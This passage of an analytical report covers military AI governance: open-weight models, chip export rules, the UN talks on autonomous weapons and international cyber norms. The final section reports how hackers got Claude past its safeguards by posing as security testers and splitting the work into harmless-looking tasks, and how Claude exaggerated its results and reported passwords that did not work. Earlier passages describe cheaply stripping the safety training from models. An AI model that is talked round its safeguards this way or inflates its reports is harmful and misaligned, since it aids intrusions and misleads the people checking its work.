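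The hiker detector shows how hard this definition would be to apply. It can find a soldier on a hillside without retraining, so a regulator could reasonably classify a mountain rescue tool as a weaponised capability. Gupta and Reddie propose to settle such questions by continuously testing what systems can do on given hardware, and to tighten export thresholds when a dangerous task turns out to need less powerful hardware. But for drone vision, the threshold would have to be low enough to cover a $249 module that export controls have already failed to keep out of Russian weapons. Gupta and Reddie also want the US testing centre CAISI to run the tests under independent governance, but the centre has since moved closer to the White House.

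Gupta and Reddie do not call computing power irrelevant, and for some military tasks it clearly matters.

### Which military uses need a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Many military tasks do not need one.

| Task | Model that can do it | Where it runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising and tracking targets | Millions of parameters | A small computer on the drone | Combat use in Ukraine |
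| Searching and summarising documents | Billions of parameters | A server on site | Lockheed Martin's Llama tool |
| Writing software and running AI agents | A large open-weight model | Several data-centre chips | PLA notices, with no published results |
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | A frontier model or one close to it | Many data-centre chips | Tests of Zhipu's newest model |

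Chinese military researchers have also published work on vision models. According to AsiaOne, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video and support targeting after losing contact. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

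Hacking is the military use that most clearly calls for frontier models, but the best closed models do not stay ahead of open ones for long. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An army without its own frontier model may therefore need to wait only a few months before it can download one.

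An army that downloads an openly released model still needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot recently released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. It is far too big to run on a drone or an office computer. An army that wants to run thousands of copies at once to search enemy networks for weaknesses needs a great many data-centre chips, even though the weights are free.

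### Gomes on the costs of restricting access

Restricting open-weight models would also affect civilian users, most of all in countries that cannot train their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Open weights let a government or hospital in other countries adapt a model on its own computers without sending data abroad. Gomes argues that if Western governments cut off this supply, users will turn to foreign cloud services, smuggled chips and providers outside Western rules, and regulators will see less of what they do.

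The House investigation partly supports this. It found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and because no American open-weight model competes on price and performance. A ban on American releases would probably lead more users to choose Chinese models. Gomes's own evidence is less direct. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited chatbots. Neither concerns people who had lost access to open weights.

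Restrictions on American releases have probably come too late to limit the PLA, because good Chinese models are available. They might have had more effect in 2023, when a team like ChatBIT's had fewer strong models to build on.

Gomes also points out that keeping a model closed does not prevent retraining. Researchers used OpenAI's service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 with ten examples, for less than $0.20, and the method also worked on Llama 2. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers upload and close their accounts, while Meta has no control over downloaded copies of Llama.

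Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips instead of restricting weights. Tamper-resistant modules would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines and report periodically to a licensing authority. In military systems without an internet connection, the chip could check its licence locally and slow down when the licence expired.

This could work in commercial data centres, but an army seems unlikely to accept it, because commanders would depend on an outside authority to keep their computers running in wartime. They could also avoid the scheme by using older or domestically made chips. Gomes accepts that existing chips would remain outside it for years.

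### Compute thresholds and controls on weights

Some simple arithmetic shows how far ChatBIT was from any compute threshold. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. An early Llama with 13 billion parameters learned from one to two trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 13 billion × 1–2 trillion ≈ 0.8–1.6 × 10²³ operations.

Training the original model took at least 600 times fewer operations than the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's revoked order, and at least 60 times fewer than the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The military retraining took far fewer still. If each of the 100,000 records had 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would need about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a few data-centre chips can finish in a day.

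Lowering the compute threshold would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to cover a small military adaptation would also cover thousands of harmless models. EU guidelines give someone who modifies a general-purpose model a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes notes that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant. Compute thresholds are better suited to making a few large developers test their models before release, while they can still withhold the weights.

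The United States has tried to control model weights directly only once. In 2025, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Rule), which required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the control applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered any version of Llama.

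An export control that covered open weights would have amounted to a ban on publishing them, because a file on a public website is available in every country. It would also have applied only to developers subject to American law.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The United States formally removed its control on model weights on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that tightened controls on access to chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) explains that Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips over the internet even when they could not buy them. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits.

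The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. It covers companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one large customer among several small sites. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Because BIS fears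 diversion, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies.

A project like ChatBIT needs a tiny fraction of 760 chips. The PLA can also run any published model on hardware inside China, where its sensitive work has to stay anyway. The rule could still slow Chinese companies that rent thousands of chips abroad to train new models, and so delay the open-weight models that the PLA would download next. Most of those companies' customers are civilians, but the rule depends only on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese medical software firm would face the same limit as an arms manufacturer.

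## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The talks mainly concern armed forces, which the AI Act and most summit declarations leave out. In September 2026 the participating states agreed on draft elements for an instrument. Two months later they gave themselves until 2028 to write it, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

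### How the CCW works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The main treaty deals mostly with procedure, while separate protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

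The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can prevent the other 127 from adopting a protocol, even though it would never have to join that protocol itself. It may want to do so because critics can cite a widely supported protocol against it, and because such a protocol can in time contribute to customary law, which binds states that never signed. A state can also block procedural decisions. In March 2022 Russia refused to accept the agenda for a round of talks on autonomous weapons, and the delegates could only meet informally.

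New rules are rare under this system. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports, citing the Guardian, that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did add a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. But anything the parties agree on has the consent of the major military powers. Campaigners against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on the CCW and obtained separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined.

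### What the expert group has drafted

The drafting body is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up the group in 2016 and opened it to every party. In 2023 they asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text.

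The group met formally for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Its report is dated 4 September 2026, but according to Human Rights Watch (2026) the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also said that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but if they give the system a category, such as tanks, and it decides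 which ones to attack, the definition covers it.

On this reading, the definition appears to cover a drone that searches an area for any truck, but not a Ukrainian drone whose pilot locks on to a truck before losing the link. A drone with both modes would presumably count, since it can search by itself.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks the definition may be too broad. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. That wording excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording might cover any sensor or analysis program that could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to give it a weapons review under Article 36. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, an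 army that connected a commercial image-recognition service to an armed drone might have to review the service as part of the weapon.

The drafts prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* forbids the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also forbids using a system if commanders cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires.

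Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful if kept under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists ways to achieve this, such as limiting target types, area, duration and the number of attacks. Operators should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

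None of this requires a person to approve each strike. Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as demanding constant direct control. That reading brings the text close to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States still objected to the phrase "human control" in 2025, arguing that the term is new, that international humanitarian law does not require it, and that states understand it differently.

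Suppose an army mounts the hiker detector on an armed drone and orders it to attack any person it finds in a two-kilometre square during one night. The December draft would forbid this order over a village, because the detector cannot tell villagers from soldiers and the commander could not limit the attack's effects as the law requires. The order might be lawful over a stretch of the front that civilians have left.

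In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons whose target profiles represent people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at serious risk. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

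For the remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning, by contrast, may be back in ordinary service by the time the weapon detects it. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the group had removed it by July 2026.

The group made further cuts in its last days. Human Rights Watch says states including Russia and the United States insisted on them.

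| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Judgement and control | Judgement and control |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No references to design and development |
| Applicable law | International law in general | International humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Technical qualities | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No references |

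Russia and the United States both develop autonomous weapons, so the cuts are good evidence that military interests shaped the text. The cuts do not show which changes came from the armed forces and which came from diplomats or lawyers who dislike new international obligations in general.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The elements went to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after delegates failed to overcome Russian objections in an all-night session, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

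The draft final document that delegates approved gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service. At the end of that period, the group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which required only elements of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". But the group must again work by consensus, so a single state can block the text in 2028 or accept it only if it is non-binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International, who called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

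Russia has consistently held that there is no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. Its delegate repeated this at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia argues that existing law already applies to these weapons, that they can reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

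The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. Jurist names both the United States and Russia as opponents of a negotiating mandate, while the Guardian's account centres on Russia. Meetings that decide by consensus have no roll-call vote, and once one country objects, others that oppose the mandate don't need to. It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have blocked the mandate alone.

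China asked in September for a mandate that all sides could accept. It has supported a narrow ban in principle for years. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems, whose characteristics include being impossible to stop once started and expanding their own abilities by learning. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that armies want.

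Several other governments value the CCW more than a quick treaty. Britain wanted a mandate that preserved the consensus reached in September. Türkiye, which makes armed drones, opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Austria, by contrast, argued in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not solve the outstanding issues, and called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

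The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down and objected that it delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue to another forum.

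### How campaigners counted 98 supportive states

The most often cited figure for the treaty's support comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the conference. The figure is the coalition's own tally of government positions, and no vote took place.

Earlier tallies were lower and used a stricter test. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) starts with the 42 states that declared, in a September 2025 statement delivered by Brazil, that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the group's draft. A year later the tally had passed 70. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 CCW parties, by the time the group finished its work.

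Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. A government can be open to a treaty without wanting talks to start now or from a particular draft, so some of the rise from 76 to 98 may come from this broader category. The September tally also included countries outside the CCW, which have no say in its decisions. But 70 of the 128 parties is a majority, and they could have started negotiations in November if the CCW decided by majority vote.

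### General Assembly votes

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. The Assembly adopted one on autonomous weapons in December 2023 (152 to 4, with 11 abstentions), another in December 2024 (166 to 3, with 15 abstentions), and a third on 1 December 2025 (164 to 6, with 7 abstentions).

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and, after the change of administration, against the third. Russia opposed all three. The UN library's catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia as an additional sponsor of the third resolution, which is probably an error given Russia's vote against it.

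The 2025 resolution called on the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Six states voted against even this mild request, so a binding treaty would probably attract more opposition.

The Assembly could also start treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated there could have clear rules and many members, but it might not include the countries with the most advanced weapons. Russia has said that discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive.

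### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The main voluntary text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. It covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks largely leave out. Endorsing states agree to carry out legal reviews of new weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life, train the people who use them, and remain able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly.

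The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed that passage before other countries endorsed the final version in November 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had joined, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia, China or India.

The United States could easily accept the declaration it had written, because the Pentagon had revised Directive 3000.09 only weeks before the launch and the two texts contain much the same provisions. The declaration may have had more influence on smaller armed forces that had no policy of their own, but no government is known to have cancelled or changed a weapon because of it.

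The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a non-binding document on subjects such as human responsibility, testing and compliance with international law.

| Document | Supporting countries | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
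| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | No |

Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the hosts did not invite it to the first two summits. Israel attended the summit in The Hague but did not sign. The signatories in A Coruña included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

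Support fell as the documents became more specific. The Hague text was little more than an agreement to keep talking, while the Seoul text mentioned human control over nuclear weapons. The American refusal in 2026 was probably due more to the change of administration than to the text's specificity. It fits the US vote against the General Assembly resolution two months earlier and the Pentagon's campaign against suppliers' limits. Since none of these documents is legally binding, the refusals suggest that some governments expect even voluntary commitments to restrict them.

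### Peaceful uses and the trade in components

The CCW talks have protected civilian technology from the start. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that CCW measures should not hamper "progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". The word "access" matters to countries that import their technology and worry that arms control will lead to export controls.

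The principle is not binding, but any state can invoke it in a forum that decides by consensus. States would immediately invoke it against a proposal to restrict cameras, small processors or person-detection software, because rescue services and factories use them too. The principle therefore steers delegates towards regulating weapons rather than their components. Under another of the 2019 principles, states should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining a weapon, but only when they develop or acquire new weapons systems.

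The December 2025 draft would have placed one limit on the spread of weapons. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL", apart from a few for training and developing countermeasures. This would have affected very little trade, because almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere. Even a drone that attacks every vehicle it detects could be used lawfully over a stretch of desert that contains only tanks.

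The limit would also have applied only to complete systems. The definition requires at least one weapon, so a $249 Nvidia module or a downloaded detector does not meet it. A shop that sold the module to a Russian drone maker might violate export controls but not this text.

The September cuts removed the references to design and development, which moved the text further from the supply side. Governments would still have to review new weapons, and those party to Additional Protocol I would also have to do so at the development stage. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. An instrument based on these elements would mainly regulate how armed forces use finished weapons. Export controls and company licences would be left to deal with the routes by which autonomous targeting spread in Ukraine,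 such as public software and the resale of parts.

### Whether dual use makes a ban unworkable

Opponents of a ban often argue that it could not work because the technology is dual-use. Inspectors would find the same chips and software in a weapons factory and a warehouse, so a country could cheat with little risk of discovery.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue that inspectors under any arms control agreement must see enough to detect cheating, but a state will refuse inspections that expose its military secrets. They argue that whether an agreement can satisfy both needs depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian versions of a technology, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy.

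If the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, as a missile submarine and a ferry do, a little information is enough to tell them apart, and satellites may supply it. If they look alike but are found in few places, inspectors can examine those places closely. Uranium enrichment, for example, can serve a power station or a bomb, but it requires large, specialized plants. Cooperation is hardest when the versions are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, because inspectors would have to look closely at many sites, and each visit could reveal something unrelated to the agreement.

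Image recognition has both of these properties. The hiker detector's file looks the same on a rescue service's laptop as on an army's. Similar software runs in cars, phones and security cameras, and an army may use it for guarding bases as well as for targeting. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is therefore a strong reason against any treaty that would limit who may have the technology and rely on inspectors to check.

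For autonomous weapons, the hardest distinction is between two military versions of the same system. An attack drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that doesn't can have the same airframe, camera and processor, and differ by a few lines of code. An inspector who could perfectly separate civilian from military technology would still face this problem. A state could also show inspectors the supervised version and install the unsupervised one afterwards.

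The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, shows that a treaty can ban a weapon and still protect civilian use of the same technology. It bans by purpose, treating any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but banned as a weapon. The convention also has a clause against hampering peaceful chemistry, much like the CCW's guiding principle.

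The comparison has limits. The quantity of a chemical helps show its purpose, since a small waterworks does not need a thousand tonnes of chlorine. Quantity is less useful for judging the purpose of a detector, because an army can make any number of copies from one file. The chemical convention also has a permanent inspectorate, and nobody has proposed one in the CCW elements. Even with that inspectorate, investigators found Syria's air force responsible for several chlorine attacks carried out after the country joined the convention in 2013.

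Those findings relied on evidence from the attacks, such as gas cylinders, samples and witnesses' accounts. A ban on using certain autonomous weapons could rely on similar evidence. Russia's later V2U drones had no modem, which ruled out a pilot but did not show whether the drones had chosen their own targets. A record inside the drone of what it detected, and of who approved the attack, could show whether they had. The group's earlier draft required traceability, which would have helped to produce such records, but the adopted report does not require it.

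A ban can also work without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, even though lasers are highly dual-use. It forbids only laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat, so surgical lasers and military rangefinders remain legal. No state has openly fielded a weapon of the forbidden kind. But armies had other ways to achieve the same military effect, while an army under heavy jamming has few substitutes for a drone that can finish an attack by itself.

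Whether a weapons ban survives may depend more on the weapon's military value than on whether it has civilian uses. Anti-personnel mines have no civilian use, and the 1997 treaty against them is simple to understand and has more than 160 members. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they wanted mines available for their own defence.

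## International cyber norms and military hacking with AI

Armed forces and intelligence agencies break into foreign computers to steal secrets, disrupt opponents and prepare for war. The main international text on how states should behave online is a set of eleven voluntary norms from 2015. The norms do not exclude the military, so they cover soldiers as well as civilian officials. But they rule out little that international law allows, and they predate AI models that can find software flaws and carry out much of an intrusion.

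### The eleven norms of 2015

Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the international cyber norms in June 2015. *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes these negotiations as the most influential on the subject. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists the norms as items (a) to (k).

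| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make digital technology more secure and prevent harmful practices |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of identifying the attacker |
| (c) | Not knowingly allow internationally wrongful acts from their territory |
| (d) | Cooperate against terrorist and criminal uses |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
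| (f) | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| (i) | Protect the supply chain and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies |
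| (k) | Not harm other states' emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks |

Norm (f) matters most for military hackers. Under it, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. This applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so the norm does not protect a power station that an army may lawfully attack in wartime. The report's summary leaves out the condition about international law, which makes the norm look stricter than it is.

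Under norm (k), which has no such condition, states should not "conduct or knowingly support activity to harm" the information systems of emergency response teams, the specialists who contain cyberattacks and restore systems. But an earlier paragraph weakens all eleven norms by stating that they are not meant to prohibit anything international law otherwise permits.

Under norm (j), states should "encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities in information and communications technologies. The norm does not clearly require intelligence agencies to report the flaws they find themselves.

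The United States had wanted the norms on critical infrastructure and response teams, according to *The 2015 GGE Report* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. All UN members have since agreed by consensus to be guided by the UN experts' report.

### From the 2025 report to a permanent forum

A working group open to every UN member took over the talks and adopted its last report on 11 July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the eleven norms and adds none. It does not rule out new norms, or binding obligations if states decide that existing law has gaps.

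Its main paragraph on AI calls technologies "neutral in and of themselves". It says that AI can create both vulnerabilities and ways to fix them, and that language models have made malicious activity easier, for example by generating malware. It also says that states need to secure AI systems and their training data, but it does not specify what a government's military hackers may do with AI.

The report also expresses concern about the growing market for hacking tools, but insists that states, especially developing countries, should keep access to them for lawful purposes. This protects governments' own ability to hack, whereas a similar principle in the UN talks on autonomous weapons is meant to protect civilian technology.

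The General Assembly then endorsed a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, in resolution 80/16, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* calls it the first permanent UN forum on ICT security since talks began in 1998. It works in five-year cycles, with a review conference in the fifth year.

States disagree over the same issues in the new body as they did in the old one. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the first full session in July 2026. Other governments consider the present framework sufficient and want to focus on implementing it. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the consensus rule gives any state a veto, and that a permanent body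 has no final deadline to force a compromise.

AI is likely to take up more of the time of the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security. The working group that preceded the mechanism had no specific mandate to deal with AI. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, countries including France, Japan and Brazil described AI in July as a force multiplier that automates the search for flaws and helps attackers with few resources. Some delegations did not want to duplicate other UN talks on AI. One of the mechanism's two thematic groups will examine how new technology affects critical infrastructure. That group was due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

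The group may struggle to get expert advice. States blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend the mechanism's formal sessions, and one objection was enough to exclude an organisation. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records that eight states objected and did not change their positions after talks with the chair. Many of the excluded organisations operate networks or respond to attacks. Governments still disagree over whether the thematic groups may hear from these organisations informally.

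### Espionage, peacetime attacks and war

International law treats state hacking differently depending on its purpose and effects.

International law has no general ban on **espionage**, and none of the eleven norms mentions it. A government that copies another's emails may break that country's criminal law, but most governments do the same and have little wish to prohibit it. An intruder who can read files can often delete them too, so the victim may not know whether it has found a spy or preparations for an attack.

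**Peacetime operations that fall short of an armed attack** include shutting down a ministry's website or wiping a company's computers. Few cyber operations are serious enough to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits, or as an armed attack, which gives the victim a right of self-defence. The 2025 United Nations report notes that less serious operations may still violate a state's sovereignty or the ban on intervening in its affairs. Governments disagree about how much these principles forbid. Britain said in 2018 that sovereignty does not create a separate rule against such operations, while France said in 2019 that a cyberattack on its systems can violate its sovereignty.

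International humanitarian law applies to military hacking in war, just as it applies to artillery. A power grid that supplies a military headquarters can be a lawful target. Governments and lawyers still disagree over whether switching off a system without damaging it counts as an "attack", and whether civilian data has the same protection as a civilian building. If data does not, an army could delete a city's tax records without breaking the rules on targeting.

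### The two cybercrime conventions

The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalize acts such as breaking into computers, intercepting private data, damaging data, disrupting systems, and making or selling tools for these purposes. Parties must also give their police powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and must help one another with investigations. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States but not Russia or China.

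The UN Convention against Cybercrime covers similar offences and adds others, such as sharing intimate images without consent. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th state joins. The convention also lets states exchange electronic evidence about serious crimes that do not involve hacking. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use this to pursue critics abroad.

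Neither convention regulates a state's own military operations. Both require governments to prosecute people who act "without right" or without authority, and a soldier following lawful orders usually has authority under national law. According to its official commentary, the Budapest Convention does not affect lawful government action to protect national security. This is close to a military exclusion, though it appears in the commentary rather than the convention's text.

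The victim's country can still charge a foreign soldier with a crime under its own laws. In 2020, for example, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers with hacking. But Russia does not extradite its citizens, and both conventions let a state refuse legal assistance that would harm its security. Suspects who travel abroad are at greater risk of arrest. In July 2025, Italian police arrested a Chinese man in Milan whom the United States accused of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security.

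### State operations since 2015

Six months after the experts agreed on the norms, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and the EU later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. A Russian expert had helped write the norm against such attacks. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, so humanitarian law applied, but cutting power to homes in winter is hard to justify as an attack on a military target.

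In February 2022, an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network. The EU, Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia. Ukraine's army used the network, which gave Russia a military reason to attack it. But the attack also cut off civilians in several countries and disabled remote control of thousands of German wind turbines.

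American agencies reported in February 2024 that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. Because the group had not damaged anything, its activity was probably outside norm (f), even though it was preparing for the kind of disruption the norm is meant to prevent.

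On 29 December 2025 attackers tried to sabotage more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats almost half a million homes. They destroyed some equipment but did not cut off heat or power. In January 2026 Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, linked the attack to a group that American officials associate with Russia's security service, the FSB. The security company ESET instead suspected Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence. Both groups are linked to the Russian state, but a government that wants to sanction a particular unit needs to know which one was responsible.

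The United States carried out the best-attributed attack on infrastructure in 2026. During the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January, much of Caracas lost power. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that US Cyber Command had taken part. The New York Times later reported, citing officials, that a cyberattack had cut the power. Power returned within minutes in most areas, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured waited up to 36 hours. Bombing that night may have caused some of the damage.

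The United States clearly impaired a public service on purpose. Whether the attack breached norm (f) depends on whether it violated international law, which depends on whether the raid itself was lawful. Many lawyers thought the raid was unlawful, and the norm does not help settle that question. It is unknown whether Claude or any other AI was used in the power cut.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

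In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state group. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made only a few important decisions in each operation. The hackers got past its safeguards by pretending to be security testers and dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so people still had to check the results.

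Outside researchers could not confirm much of Anthropic's account because the company published few technical details. The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult that work was, and the people who chose the targets and built the system around Claude may have supplied most of the skill. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it can catch misuse, but it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed.

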